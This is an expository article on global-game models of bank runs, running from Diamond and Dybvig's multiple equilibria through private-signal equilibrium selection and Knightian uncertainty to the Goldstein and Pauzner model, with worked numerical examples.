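# Global-game models of bank runs: private signals, the switching point and Knightian uncertainty

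## Why depositors run, and why the classic model cannot say when

A bank run is a rush by depositors to take their money out of a bank before it fails. The rush can cause the failure, because a bank lends out most of its deposits for long periods and cannot call the loans back at short notice without a loss. Each depositor therefore has to judge both how strong the bank is and what the other depositors will do. Economists treat this as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Global games, a class of models that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, predict the outcome of such problems when each person sees a slightly inaccurate private signal of the facts. Global-game models of bank runs build on an older model that explains why runs are possible but not when they happen.

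### The model of 1983

A bank holds illiquid assets and owes liquid debts. An asset is illiquid if selling it early brings in less than the present value of what it would pay later. Deposits are liquid because they pay a fixed sum on demand. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) set out to explain why people want this arrangement even though it makes runs possible.

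Their model has three dates. At date 0 each depositor gives the bank one unit of money to invest. The investment returns 1 if the bank liquidates it at date 1, and R, which is more than 1, if the bank holds it until date 2. At date 1 each depositor learns whether she needs cash at once. A share λ of depositors, called impatient, do need it, and the rest, called patient, can wait. Nobody else can observe a depositor's need, so no insurer could write a policy against it.

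The bank offers a substitute for that missing insurance. Any depositor may withdraw a promised sum r at date 1, and those who wait divide whatever the remaining investments yield at date 2. If r is above 1, an impatient depositor gets more than her own investment would have returned at date 1. Patient depositors fund this by accepting less than R.

Under a sequential service rule, the bank pays r to each person in order of arrival until its assets run out. A depositor's payment depends on her place in line, not on how many people are behind her. Without this rule, the bank could count the people in line first and scale every payment down. Calomiris and Gorton (1991), in *The Origins of Banking Panics*, report that critics soon focused on the rule because panics would not arise in the model without it, and Diamond and Dybvig had assumed it rather than explained it. Later theorists justified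 it by assuming that depositors are too isolated from one another to coordinate their withdrawals.

### A run in numbers

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example with 100 depositors, a long-run return of R = 2 and a quarter of depositors impatient (λ = 0.25). Each depositor is risk-averse and gets utility 1 − 1/c from consuming c. Someone who invests alone gets 1 if she is impatient and 2 if patient, for an expected utility of 0.375. The best contract a bank can offer pays r = 1.28 early and 1.813 late, which raises expected utility to 0.391. The average payoff falls from 1.75 to 1.68, so only people who dislike risk enough would want the deposit.

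If the 25 impatient depositors alone withdraw, the bank pays out 25 × 1.28 = 32 and liquidates 32 of its 100 units. The other 68 double in value to 136, and each of the 75 depositors who waited receives 136/75 = 1.813. Now let n stand for the share of all depositors who withdraw at date 1, whatever their reason. The bank must liquidate nr per depositor, so each person who waits receives

late payoff = (1 − nr)R / (1 − n),

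or nothing once nr reaches 1. The table follows this payoff as withdrawals rise; the lecture notes *Bank Runs* work several of the same cases.

| Share withdrawing (n) | Payoff from withdrawing | Payoff from waiting | Better choice for a patient depositor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.813 | wait |
| 0.50 | 1.28 | 1.44 | wait |
| 0.5625 | 1.28 | 1.28 | either |
| 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.32 | withdraw |
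| 1.00 | 1 on average | 0 | withdraw |

The tipping point is the share at which the two payoffs are equal. Setting r = (1 − nr)R/(1 − n) and multiplying out gives r − nr = R − nrR, and so

n = (R − r) / (r(R − 1)) = (2 − 1.28) / 1.28 = 0.5625.

Since 25 per cent of depositors withdraw in any case, a patient depositor does better by running once about 42 per cent of the patient ones run. The formula also shows that more insurance makes a run easier to start. The tipping point would be 0.82 if the bank promised only 1.10, and 0.43 if it promised 1.40. At r = 1 runs disappear, but depositors get only what they could have had by investing alone, so the demand deposit, in Diamond and Dybvig's words, "provides no liquidity services."

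Strategic complementarity means that an action becomes more attractive as more people take it. Withdrawal has this property over most of the table: the gain from withdrawing instead of waiting is −0.53 when a quarter of depositors withdraw and +0.96 when three quarters do. The gain peaks at 1.28 when n = 0.78, the point at which the bank exhausts its assets. Beyond that point the property fails, because more withdrawals only reduce the chance of reaching the counter in time, and the average gain falls back to 1.

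A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Diamond describes it here as a forecast that comes true when everyone believes it. A forecast of 25 withdrawals qualifies, because patient depositors who believe it will wait, and so does a forecast of 100. A forecast of 99 does not, because all 100 depositors would withdraw if they believed it. The same bank with the same assets therefore has multiple equilibria, including a good one and a run. In a third, the fraction of depositors who withdraw is exactly 0.5625 and patient depositors are indifferent between withdrawing and waiting, but the smallest disturbance would lead to one of the other two.

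Both stable equilibria persist when depositors' expectations change slightly. A patient depositor who expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25 still waits. Diamond argues that a run nobody expected can start only if something happens that nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. A newspaper report that the bank is in trouble could start a run even if many readers know it is false, since they may expect other readers to act on it.

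A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on indefinitely. In Diamond's example, the values of r, R and λ are common knowledge, and so is the soundness of the bank. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing that the bank is sound. Allen and Gale, in *Intermediation and crises*, illustrate the difference with two depositors, each of whom has a private number and needs cash at once if it is below 1. Both numbers lie within 0.1 of a common value that neither depositor sees, so they can differ by up to 0.2. A depositor whose number is 1.1 can wait, but the other's number could be 0.9. She is sure that the other can wait only if her own number is at least 1.2. To be sure that the other has the same assurance about her, she needs at least 1.4, and each further level of knowledge adds 0.2. However high the two numbers are, some level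 of knowledge is missing, so it is never common knowledge that both depositors can wait. Carlsson and van Damme showed that private noise of this kind can leave a coordination game with a single equilibrium.

### What the model leaves out

Diamond and Dybvig proposed remedies for runs. If a bank knows that a quarter of its depositors need cash, it can announce that it will close the counter after 25 withdrawals. Those who wait are then certain of 1.813, so nobody has a reason to run, and the bank never has to carry out the threat. The remedy works less well when λ varies from year to year, because the bank will sometimes turn away people who need their money. Government deposit insurance avoids this, since a government can pay the promised sums out of taxes after seeing how many people have withdrawn.

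The model gives no probability of a run on a bank without such protection. Diamond and Dybvig observed that people would still deposit if they thought a run was unlikely enough. Goldstein and Pauzner, in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, regard the missing probability as the central gap, because banks make people better off in one equilibrium and worse off in the other. Without that probability, nobody can tell whether deposits are worth having.

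With Diamond's numbers, even a small risk of a run can make the deposit worse than investing alone. Allen and Gale assume that every depositor recovers 1 in a run, which has a utility of zero on Diamond's scale. If a run has probability π, the deposit is then worth (1 − π) × 0.391, which exceeds the 0.375 from investing alone only if π is below about 4 per cent. Under strict sequential service the limit would be lower, since the people at the back of the line get nothing. The model does not determine π, and is equally consistent with a risk of 1 per cent and one of 40 per cent.

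Goldstein and Pauzner also object that Diamond and Dybvig chose r as if the good equilibrium were certain, and so assumed away any link between the size of the promised payment and the likelihood of a run. Such a link is plausible because the tipping point falls as r rises. But the tipping point only measures how many withdrawals would justify a run, not how likely depositors are to expect that many.

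### Random panic or bad fundamentals

Economists had two older explanations for what starts a run. In the first, depositors panic together, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the bank. Theorists call the trigger a sunspot, meaning any event that everyone can see and that matters only because people expect one another to react to it. In the second, the cause is bad fundamentals. Depositors learn that loans are going bad or that a recession is near, and they withdraw because they expect the bank to be unable to pay.

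The classic evidence for panic comes from the American banking collapse of the 1930s, in which more than 9,000 banks suspended operations in four years. Friedman and Schwartz (1965), in *Bank Failures*, argued that runs became partly self-justifying whatever the quality of a bank's assets. Banks that needed cash sold bonds, which pushed bond prices down and weakened every other bank that held the same bonds. After Britain left the gold standard in 1931, American government bonds lost 10 per cent of their value and high-grade corporate bonds 20 per cent, which Friedman and Schwartz attributed to forced selling rather than poor lending in the 1920s. They also pointed to the Bank of United States, a New York bank that failed in December 1930 and whose later payments to creditors suggested that its assets had not been greatly impaired. Canada had no bank failures or runs, although its national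 product fell by 49 per cent, against 53 per cent in the United States, so a deep slump is not enough to cause runs. The American runs may still have had some basis, because Canada's ten large banks had some 3,000 branches among them and their loans were better spread than those of a small-town American bank.

Evidence for the other account comes mostly from an earlier period. Gorton's *Banking Panics and Business Cycles* (1988) studied the United States between 1865 and 1914 and found that a panic occurred whenever the liabilities of failed businesses, a leading indicator of recession, reached a threshold. Allen and Gale reproduce his chronology, in which panics accompanied seven of eleven business cycles, including the five with the steepest falls in pig-iron output. The match is good but not exact, since output fell by 22 per cent after 1910 without a panic and by only 4 per cent in the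 cycle that contained the panic of 1896.

Calomiris and Gorton then tested the two accounts against each other. In one descendant of the Diamond and Dybvig model, panics came from chance surges in the need for cash, above all at planting and harvest. If that were right, unusually heavy withdrawals should have come before panics. Calomiris and Gorton compared New York banks in the same week of different years and found eighteen occasions when the pressure was plainly greater than before a panic, yet no panic followed. Share prices were a better predictor. They fell by between 8 and 19 per cent in the three months before each of the five main panics, far more than when withdrawals were heavy but no panic followed. Two conditions together, a real fall in share prices of more than about 7.4 per cent and a rise of over 50 per cent in the liabilities of failed businesses, identified every panic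 for which they had data, plus the near-panic of 1896, and nothing else.

That result is less decisive than it sounds. The two cut-offs are almost exactly the mildest values recorded before a panic, so Calomiris and Gorton fitted the rule to the few events it explains. Heavy seasonal withdrawals are also a poor proxy for sunspots, which could set off a run with no warning in the data. Gorton himself had complained that a theory cannot be tested if it does not connect depositors' beliefs to anything observable. His own threshold also did not hold in the 1930s, the period on which Friedman and Schwartz relied.

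A link between bad news and runs does not rule out panic. Depositors may run on a weakened bank even though they would have stayed had they expected others to stay, and the rest of this literature calls this a panic run. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, later collected 3,984 American runs and found that they were more likely at weak banks but also occurred at other banks. Theory lacked an account in which fundamentals determine whether depositors panic.

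### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

Supplying the missing probability helps only if depositors can reason with probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds or can work them out from many similar cases, from uncertainty, where they cannot. An insurer with records of thousands of houses faces risk when it insures another against fire, while the founder of a new kind of business has no such records and faces uncertainty. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity.

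People who do not know the odds may not act on a single best guess. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* illustrated this with two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black. Preferring the first urn for red implies that they give red in the second a probability below one half, and preferring it for black implies the same for black. No single guess fits both preferences, because the two probabilities must add up to one.

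Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that allows for such choices. Under maxmin expected utility a person holds a set P of probability distributions instead of a single one. She values an action a by its lowest expected utility over the set,

V(a) = min over p in P of E_p[u(a)],

and picks the action with the highest such value. Take a bet that pays 100 if she names the colour of the ball drawn, and let utility equal money. She thinks the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet on red is then worth 0.4 × 100 = 40. A bet on black is also worth 40, because the worst case for black is the one with 60 red balls. Either colour from the first urn is worth 50, which reproduces Ellsberg's pattern. She would also take a sure 45 over either bet on the second urn, though someone who settled on the middle of the range would not. The worst case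 depends on the action: a person who holds both bets on the second urn is certain of 100.

By the same arithmetic, a depositor who would wait if she put a single probability on a full run may withdraw if she can give only a range. Suppose a patient depositor in Diamond's example thinks that either the impatient quarter will withdraw or everyone will, and gives the full run a probability q. Waiting is worth 1.813(1 − q), and withdrawing is worth 1.28(1 − q) + q. At q = 0.25 she compares 1.36 with 1.21 and waits. If she can say only that q lies between 0.10 and 0.40, a range with the same midpoint, the maxmin rule values both actions at their worst case, q = 0.40. Waiting is then worth 1.09 and withdrawing 1.17, so she withdraws, though she has had no worse news about the bank. She would have waited had she put the upper limit at 0.30, but the rule takes the range as given, so she has to set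 that limit by her own judgement.

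## How small private noise leaves one switching point

In Allen and Gale's example, two depositors could each be sure that the other was able to wait and still lack the unlimited chain of knowledge that common knowledge requires. Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 showed that people may act differently without common knowledge, even if the chain breaks off only after many steps. Two players would gain by taking a risky action together, but only in one of two states of the world, and only the first player sees the state. If the state is favourable, her computer automatically sends a message, the other player's computer confirms it, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one fails to arrive. Each message has a small chance of failing, and each player sees how many messages her own computer sent.

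Suppose the first player's machine sent one message and got no answer. Either the message or the answer went missing, and the message is more likely to have done so, because an answer can go missing only if the message arrived. She therefore thinks it more likely than not that the other player has heard nothing. If the unfavourable state is more common, a player who has heard nothing plays safe. If the loss from acting alone also exceeds the gain from acting together, the first player plays safe too. The same reasoning applies to a player whose machine sent two messages, then three, and so on. The players therefore never take the risky action, even after a thousand messages, although they could take it if the state were common knowledge.

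### The two-player game

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, replaced the messages with noise in what the players observe. In a global game, chance picks the actual game from a whole class of games, and each player gets a slightly inaccurate signal of which one it is. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, a survey of the field, open with one of Carlsson and van Damme's examples. Two players choose whether to invest, which for a depositor means staying with the bank. The payoffs depend on a fundamental θ:

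| | Other stays | Other withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | θ | θ − 1 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 |

Withdrawing is a safe action here because its payoff depends on neither θ nor the other player's choice. If both players know θ exactly, each does best to withdraw when θ is below 0 and to stay when θ is above 1, whatever the other does. These two ranges are called the dominance regions. When θ is between 0 and 1, each player wants to do what the other does, so both staying is an equilibrium, and so is both withdrawing.

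If each player instead sees only θ plus some private noise, a player with a signal just above 0 withdraws because the other player's signal may lie in the lower dominance region. This gives a player with a slightly higher signal a reason to withdraw too. Without a dominance region, this process could not start, and two equilibria would remain, one in which everybody stays at every signal and one in which everybody withdraws at every signal.

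Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, the process leaves a single outcome as the noise vanishes. If the game without noise has two strict equilibria, the players end up in the risk-dominant one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced this term in a 1988 book on choosing between equilibria. In a symmetric game, an action is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. Under that belief, the expected payoff from staying is θ − ½, so staying is risk-dominant when θ is above ½.

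The general definition of risk dominance multiplies what each of the two players would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. At θ = 0.4, a player who leaves the equilibrium in which both stay loses 0.4, and one who leaves the equilibrium in which both withdraw loses 0.6. The products are 0.16 and 0.36, so withdrawing is risk-dominant, although both players would be better off if both stayed.

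In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), Carlsson and van Damme use a bet to challenge many game theorists' expectation that sensible players will settle on the equilibrium that is better for both. A person who accepts the bet wins $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that person declines. They think many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person. Someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to accept or decline would expect to lose $40,000, and accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90 per cent sure that the other will accept. Harsanyi and Selten themselves ranked mutual benefit above risk dominance. Carlsson and van Damme's theorem is a reason to reverse that order, because it derives risk dominance from the players' information instead of assuming it.

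Oyama's lecture slides *Global Games* (2024) give a short proof that also covers players with different payoffs. Let p₁ be the lowest probability of player 2 staying at which player 1 is willing to stay, and define p₂ in the same way for player 2. Both fall as θ rises, and both staying is risk-dominant when p₁ + p₂ is below 1. Suppose each player switches from withdrawing to staying at some signal, and consider how likely each thinks the other is to stay when she receives that signal. If the players have no prior information about θ, these two probabilities add up to 1, because both depend only on the difference between the same two noise terms. For example, if player 1 thinks player 2 is 70 per cent likely to stay, player 2 must think player 1 is 30 per cent likely to stay. Each player is indifferent at her own switching point, so the two probabilities equal p₁ and p₂, which must therefore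 add up to 1. As the noise shrinks, both switching points converge to the one θ at which p₁ + p₂ equals 1, where the risk-dominant choice changes from withdrawing to staying.

### Eliminating strategies round by round

With many players, the same game describes a simple bank run. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, start from a version of Diamond and Dybvig's bank in which depositors have logarithmic utility. The best contract then lets anyone withdraw exactly the unit she paid in, which has a utility of log 1 = 0. Let θ be the logarithm of the long-run return. Early withdrawals force the bank to liquidate investments at a cost, and if a share n of the patient depositors withdraw, the utility of waiting falls to θ − n. Since n is 1 − s, where s is the share who stay,

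payoff from staying = θ + s − 1, payoff from withdrawing = 0.

Suppose each depositor's signal is x = θ + ε, where the noise ε is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1, independently for each depositor. Suppose also that before seeing her signal, a depositor regards every value of θ as equally likely (a flat prior). Her best estimate of θ is then x. She knows that θ lies within 0.1 of x and that any other depositor's signal lies within 0.2 of x.

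A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the other players do. In round 1, a depositor with a signal below 0 withdraws, because staying would lose money on average even if everyone else stayed. In round 2, depositors expect anyone with a signal below 0 to withdraw. Suppose a depositor has a signal of 0.05 and makes the most optimistic assumption still possible, that everyone with a signal above 0 will stay. The chance that any given depositor has a signal below 0 is 28 per cent, so she expects that share to withdraw. Staying is worth 0.05 − 0.28 = −0.23, so she withdraws.

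In general, if everyone with a signal below k withdraws, the chance that another depositor's signal lies below k is

(0.2 − (x − k))² / 0.08

for a depositor whose own signal x is between k and k + 0.2. Staying is worth x minus this chance at best. Setting the two equal with k = 0 gives x = 0.107, so after round 2 everyone with a signal below 0.107 must withdraw. Using 0.107 as the new k gives 0.186 in round 3, and so on.

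The same reasoning also works downward from high signals. A depositor with a signal above 1 stays whatever the others do. A depositor with a signal slightly below 1 then knows that enough others will stay, even if everyone else with a signal below 1 withdraws.

| Round | Withdraw at every signal below | Stay at every signal above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| 3 | 0.186 | 0.814 |
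| 4 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 0.292 | 0.708 |
| 10 | 0.421 | 0.579 |
| 20 | 0.488 | 0.512 |

The bounds meet at 0.5, so the only strategy that survives all the rounds is to withdraw after a signal below 0.5 and stay after a signal above it. A depositor whose signal is exactly 0.5 is indifferent. The procedure assumes only that depositors avoid dominated strategies, know that the others do, know that the others know this, and so on. It does not assume that they use a switching point or correctly guess one another's strategies.

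### The belief at the switching point

The rounds stop at 0.5 because of what a depositor believes about how her signal ranks among the others. Suppose everyone switches at the same signal x* and her own signal is exactly x*. The others stay if their signals are higher than hers. If θ is 0.1 above her signal, her noise is the lowest possible and everyone else stays. If θ is 0.1 below it, nobody else stays. If θ is 0.05 below it, a quarter of the others stay. She regards every θ in this range as equally likely, so she also regards every share of the others staying, from 0 to 1, as equally likely.

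Morris and Shin named this the Laplacian belief after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed treating unknown possibilities as equally probable. Here it follows from the information structure, whatever the shape of the noise, because a depositor with a flat prior learns nothing from her signal about whether it is high or low compared with other people's.

The average share under this belief is ½. At the switching point staying and withdrawing must be worth the same, so

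x* + ½ − 1 = 0, which gives x* = ½.

The limit of each bound in the table is a signal at which a depositor is indifferent when all the others switch at that same signal. Only ½ has this property, so both bounds must converge to ½.

The result links panic to fundamentals, which the older theory had not done. With noise of ±0.1, all patient depositors withdraw if θ is below 0.4, a quarter of them stay at 0.45, and all of them stay above 0.6. As the noise vanishes, the range between 0.4 and 0.6 shrinks to a single threshold at θ = 0.5. Whenever θ is above 0, patient depositors would be better off if they all stayed, so every run between 0 and 0.5 is a panic run. In Morris and Shin's bank, a θ of 0.5 means a long-run return of about 65 per cent. Depositors would abandon a project returning 60 per cent because liquidation is so costly in this model that the few who stayed through a full run would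 lose money.

A single threshold also makes it possible to calculate the effect of a policy. Morris and Shin consider a charge on early withdrawals. A charge of 10 per cent makes the utility of withdrawing log 0.9 = −0.105, and with very small noise the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.395. Without noise, two equilibria exist for θ between 0 and 1 before the charge and between −0.105 and 0.895 after it, so the charge's effect is undetermined for most values of θ.

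With two players, the Laplacian belief and risk dominance lead to the same choice. Carlsson and van Damme found in their stag hunt paper that this generally fails with more players. In Harsanyi and Selten's procedure, each player starts from the belief that the others choose independently, with the same probability of taking the risky action. In a large group, each player is therefore almost certain what share of the others will take it, whereas under the Laplacian belief every share is equally likely. Suppose the risky action pays s², where s is the share who take it, and the safe one pays a fixed amount w. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure sets the probability of a risky choice at 1 − w, so players take the risk if (1 − w)² is above w, which means w is below 0.382. Under the Laplacian belief, the average of s² is one third, so players in a global game take the risk only if w is below 0.333.

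### Why the result fails at zero noise

Noise of one part in a million leaves one equilibrium, while no noise at all leaves several. This is because as the noise shrinks, a depositor learns θ almost exactly but remains as uncertain as before about her rank among the depositors, since shrinking all the noise terms in proportion does not change their order. At zero noise everybody has the same signal, so there is no ranking and she can be certain of what the others will do.

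If there is no noise and all other depositors switch at 0.3, a depositor does best to switch at 0.3 too. The same is true of any other value between 0 and 1, so each is an equilibrium. With noise of ±0.1, her best switching point is 0.336, because at a signal of 0.3 she expects half the others to withdraw, and staying would leave her 0.2 worse off on average. With noise of ±0.01, it is 0.304. The adjustment gets smaller as the noise shrinks, but it is always towards 0.5, which remains the only switching point that nobody wants to change.

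Morris and Shin's survey connects this to common knowledge through a weaker notion that Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. In the two-player game with normally distributed noise, suppose both players see a signal of 0.4. If the noise is small enough, each is 99 per cent sure that θ is above 0.2, each is 99 per cent sure that the other is that sure, and so on for a thousand levels. If it were common knowledge that θ is above 0.2, both players could reasonably stay, but here the only surviving strategy has both withdraw.

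The chain has to break, however small the noise. For any cutoff, a player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below it, so no statement that θ is above some value is common p-belief in this game when p is greater than one half. Rubinstein's players are in the same position, because the player whose last message went unanswered always doubts that it arrived.

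### The general conditions

The linear payoffs made the arithmetic easy, but the argument needs much less. Let g(s, θ) be the gain from staying instead of withdrawing when a share s of the others stay. Morris and Shin assume the following:

1. The gain never falls as s rises, which is strategic complementarity.
2. The gain never falls as θ rises.
3. There is exactly one value θ* at which the gain, averaged over all shares from 0 to 1, is zero: ∫₀¹ g(s, θ*) ds = 0.
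4. Dominance regions exist at both ends.
5. The expected gain changes continuously with the signal and with the player's belief about s.

The first version of the result assumes a flat prior and payoffs that depend on each player's own signal instead of on θ. The only surviving strategy is then to withdraw when the signal is below θ* and stay when it is above, whatever the size or shape of the noise. The second version allows any smooth prior that gives every value of θ positive density, and payoffs that depend on θ itself. Under slightly stronger technical assumptions, every surviving strategy switches arbitrarily close to θ* if the noise is small enough. This is because almost any prior is nearly flat over a short range, such as the values of θ within 0.001 of the signal. When private signals are noisier, precise public information can bring back multiple equilibria.

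Condition 1 excludes banks like the one in Diamond's example, where the gain from withdrawing declines once the bank has run out of assets. Morris and Shin obtain a more limited result from a weaker condition. The gain from staying may rise and fall as long as it changes sign only once as s increases, from negative to positive, and higher signals are reliably better news about θ. The game then has exactly one equilibrium in which everyone uses the same switching point. This alone does not rule out other equilibria, in which a depositor might stay at a low signal and withdraw at a higher one.

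Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the theorem to games with any number of players and actions, including games whose players differ from one another. The extension still assumes strategic complementarity and dominance regions, and it requires that higher fundamentals make higher actions strictly more attractive. Under these conditions, only one strategy for each player survives as the noise vanishes.

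Their proof, part of which Oyama reproduces, compares the lowest and highest strategies that survive elimination. It slides the lowest strategies along the signal axis until they just meet the highest ones. At the point of contact, two players with different signals expect the same behaviour from their opponents, because a flat prior makes beliefs about differences between signals the same everywhere. But the player with the higher signal has a higher estimate of θ and should therefore choose a higher action. The two players can choose the same action only if the slide has length zero, which means the lowest and highest strategies are identical.

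Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, showed that as the noise vanishes, the outcome at a given θ depends only on the payoffs at that θ and on the shape of the noise. It does not depend on the prior, on the payoffs at other values of θ, or on which economic variable serves as the fundamental. Being close to the lower dominance region does not in itself make a bank more exposed to the chain of withdrawals that starts there. The dominance regions must exist, but they can be arbitrarily remote and improbable.

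### When the shape of the noise matters

Frankel and colleagues also found that each noise distribution leaves only one surviving strategy, but that this strategy can differ between distributions. This makes the theory less useful for prediction, since nobody can observe how the errors in depositors' private estimates are distributed.

Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023) study an example with three players in a ring in *Global Game Selections in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*. Suppose staying costs each player 1.6. In return she gets nothing if both neighbours withdraw, 1 if only her left neighbour stays, 2 if only her right neighbour stays, and 3 if both stay. Noise puts the three signals in some order, and each player is equally likely to be first, second or third. At a common switching point, the players with higher signals stay.

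Suppose the errors are related so that whenever exactly one neighbour has a higher signal, it is the right-hand one. Staying then brings in (0 + 2 + 3)/3 = 1.67 on average, which is more than the cost, and all three stay. If it is always the left-hand neighbour, staying brings in (0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.33, and all three withdraw. The payoffs are the same in both cases. If the cost were below 1.33 or above 1.67, the shape of the noise would make no difference.

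The outcome in the ring depends on the noise because each player's payoff depends on which players stay as well as how many. In a game with two actions where all players have the same payoffs and only the number who stay matters, the outcome does not depend on the noise. Morris and Shin give an example with three such players, two of whom have far more precise signals than the third. The players' beliefs at the switching point are no longer Laplacian, but all three still switch at the point that Laplacian beliefs would imply. A bank with thousands of similar depositors meets these conditions, but a bank with one very large creditor may not. Morris and Shin cite a model of currency attacks with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on whether the large trader or the small ones have better information.

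The shape of the noise can also affect the outcome when players have more than two actions, though Basteck and colleagues show that one can often avoid this problem by splitting a game into pairs of neighbouring actions. In one of their examples, three lenders decide whether to refinance a firm. A lender who refuses keeps 1, and an unsecured loan pays 0, 0.67 or 2 depending on whether none, one or both of the others lend. Under the Laplacian belief, which treats these three cases as equally likely, the loan pays 0.89 on average, so nobody lends. Suppose the firm also offers a secured loan, which pays more than the unsecured loan if the firm defaults and less if it succeeds. A lender with the Laplacian belief then prefers the secured loan to refusing and the unsecured loan to the secured one. All three lenders choose the unsecured loan, whatever the shape of the noise, so offering the secured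 loan changes the outcome even though nobody chooses it.

### Whether depositors can reason this way

Real depositors do not work through twenty rounds of elimination, let alone an endless number, and stopping early leaves many signals unsettled. After four rounds with noise of ±0.1, the argument has settled what to do below 0.245 and above 0.755, but about half of the range that had two equilibria remains open. More accurate signals leave more of that range open, because each round then extends the argument by less. With noise of ±0.01, four rounds settle only the signals below 0.045 and above 0.955. The lower bound passes 0.4 in the ninth round when the noise is ±0.1, but takes about seventy rounds when it is ±0.01. Depositors therefore need the most rounds of reasoning as the noise vanishes, which is where the theorem's prediction is sharpest.

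Morris and Shin reply that depositors can reach the equilibrium decisions by a simple rule, without thinking about what others believe. A depositor estimates θ from her signal x, supposes that every share of others staying is equally likely, and chooses the best action on that assumption. In the linear game she compares x − ½ with 0 and stays when x is above ½, as in the equilibrium.

The rule gives the right action even where its assumption that half the other depositors stay is wrong. If a depositor's signal is 0.7 and the noise is ±0.1, every other signal is at least 0.5, so everyone else stays. Staying is worth 0.2 to her under the rule and 0.7 in fact, so she stays either way. At a signal of 0.55 she should expect 72 per cent of the others to stay, but assuming half also leads her to stay. The error is largest far from the switching point, where the decision is easy, so it does not change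 her action.

The reply shows that the equilibrium does not require sophisticated people, but it does not show that people will follow the rule. The rule is the best choice only if the others behave roughly as it predicts. Suppose the other depositors have settled on switching at 0.3. A depositor with a signal of 0.4 should then expect only one in eight of them to withdraw, so staying is worth 0.275 to her. If she follows the rule, she withdraws and gets nothing. The group would move towards 0.5 only if everyone adjusted further, and experiments are needed to find out whether real groups do this.

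Global games drop the assumption that the fundamental is common knowledge, but they still assume common knowledge of the prior and the distribution of the noise. Morris and Shin also concede that the latter assumption is hard to defend literally, and they value the noise mainly as a manageable way to generate rich beliefs about other people's beliefs. A depositor who does not know her own signal's accuracy cannot calculate the chances in the table above, even for the second round.

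## Depositors who may run on a bank: the Goldstein and Pauzner model

Morris and Shin's linear game has a single run threshold partly because its bank is simple. Depositors can withdraw only what they paid in, so the bank offers them no insurance, and staying always becomes more attractive as more people stay. Diamond and Dybvig's bank insures depositors by promising early withdrawers more than they paid in, but this promise also makes runs possible. In 2005, Goldstein and Pauzner added private signals to this model to calculate the probability of a run, which Diamond and Dybvig had left undetermined, and how that probability depends on the promised payment r.

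### The bank and its depositors

Each depositor again puts in one unit at date 0, and a share λ of them turn out to be impatient at date 1. The bank's project returns 1 if the bank liquidates it at date 1. If the bank keeps it until date 2, it returns R with probability p(θ) and nothing otherwise, where p rises with θ. The fundamental θ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. This assumption about θ restricts the model little, because p can be almost any increasing function.

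The bank sets r before anyone has information about θ. At date 1 each depositor receives a private signal that lies within a small distance δ of θ, with every error in that range equally likely. Impatient depositors withdraw in any case. The payoffs of a patient depositor depend on θ and on the share n of all depositors who withdraw:

| Share withdrawing | Expected utility from withdrawing | Expected utility from waiting |
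|---|---|---|
| n below 1/r | u(r) | p(θ) × u(R(1 − rn)/(1 − n)) |
| n above 1/r | u(r)/(rn) | 0 |

In the second row the bank has run out of assets. It can pay only 1/r of its depositors, so each of the n people in line has a 1/(rn) chance of receiving r. The utility of receiving nothing is set at zero.

A patient depositor has two reasons to wait when her signal is high. The project is more likely to succeed, and other depositors have probably seen high signals too, so fewer of them will run.

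The lower dominance region follows directly from these payoffs. It ends at the value of θ that solves

p(θ) × u(R(1 − λr)/(1 − λ)) = u(r).

Below that value, a patient depositor does better to withdraw even if all the other patient depositors wait.

Diamond and Dybvig's bank has no upper region. Even if the project is certain to succeed, a depositor who waits while everyone else runs gets nothing, because the bank has to liquidate everything. Goldstein and Pauzner therefore assume that at the very highest values of θ the project is certain to succeed and also fetches R instead of 1 when the bank liquidates it early. If R is 4 and r is 1.28, the bank could then pay off every depositor by liquidating 32 per cent of its assets, so waiting is safe whatever the others do. The region can be as small as one likes. They also suggest that an outside investor who knows the return will be very high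 could buy the bank and pay its debts. They find this plausible for one bank or one country, but not for a bank that represents the whole world economy, since no outside money would be left.

Without an upper region, running at every signal is again an equilibrium. Goldstein and Pauzner answer that the same threshold would still emerge under any one of three assumptions: depositors settle on the equilibrium that is best for them all, they do not run at the highest possible signals, or their behaviour depends on their signals and changes in only one direction as signals rise. Each assumption restricts how depositors coordinate, which the theory was meant to explain.

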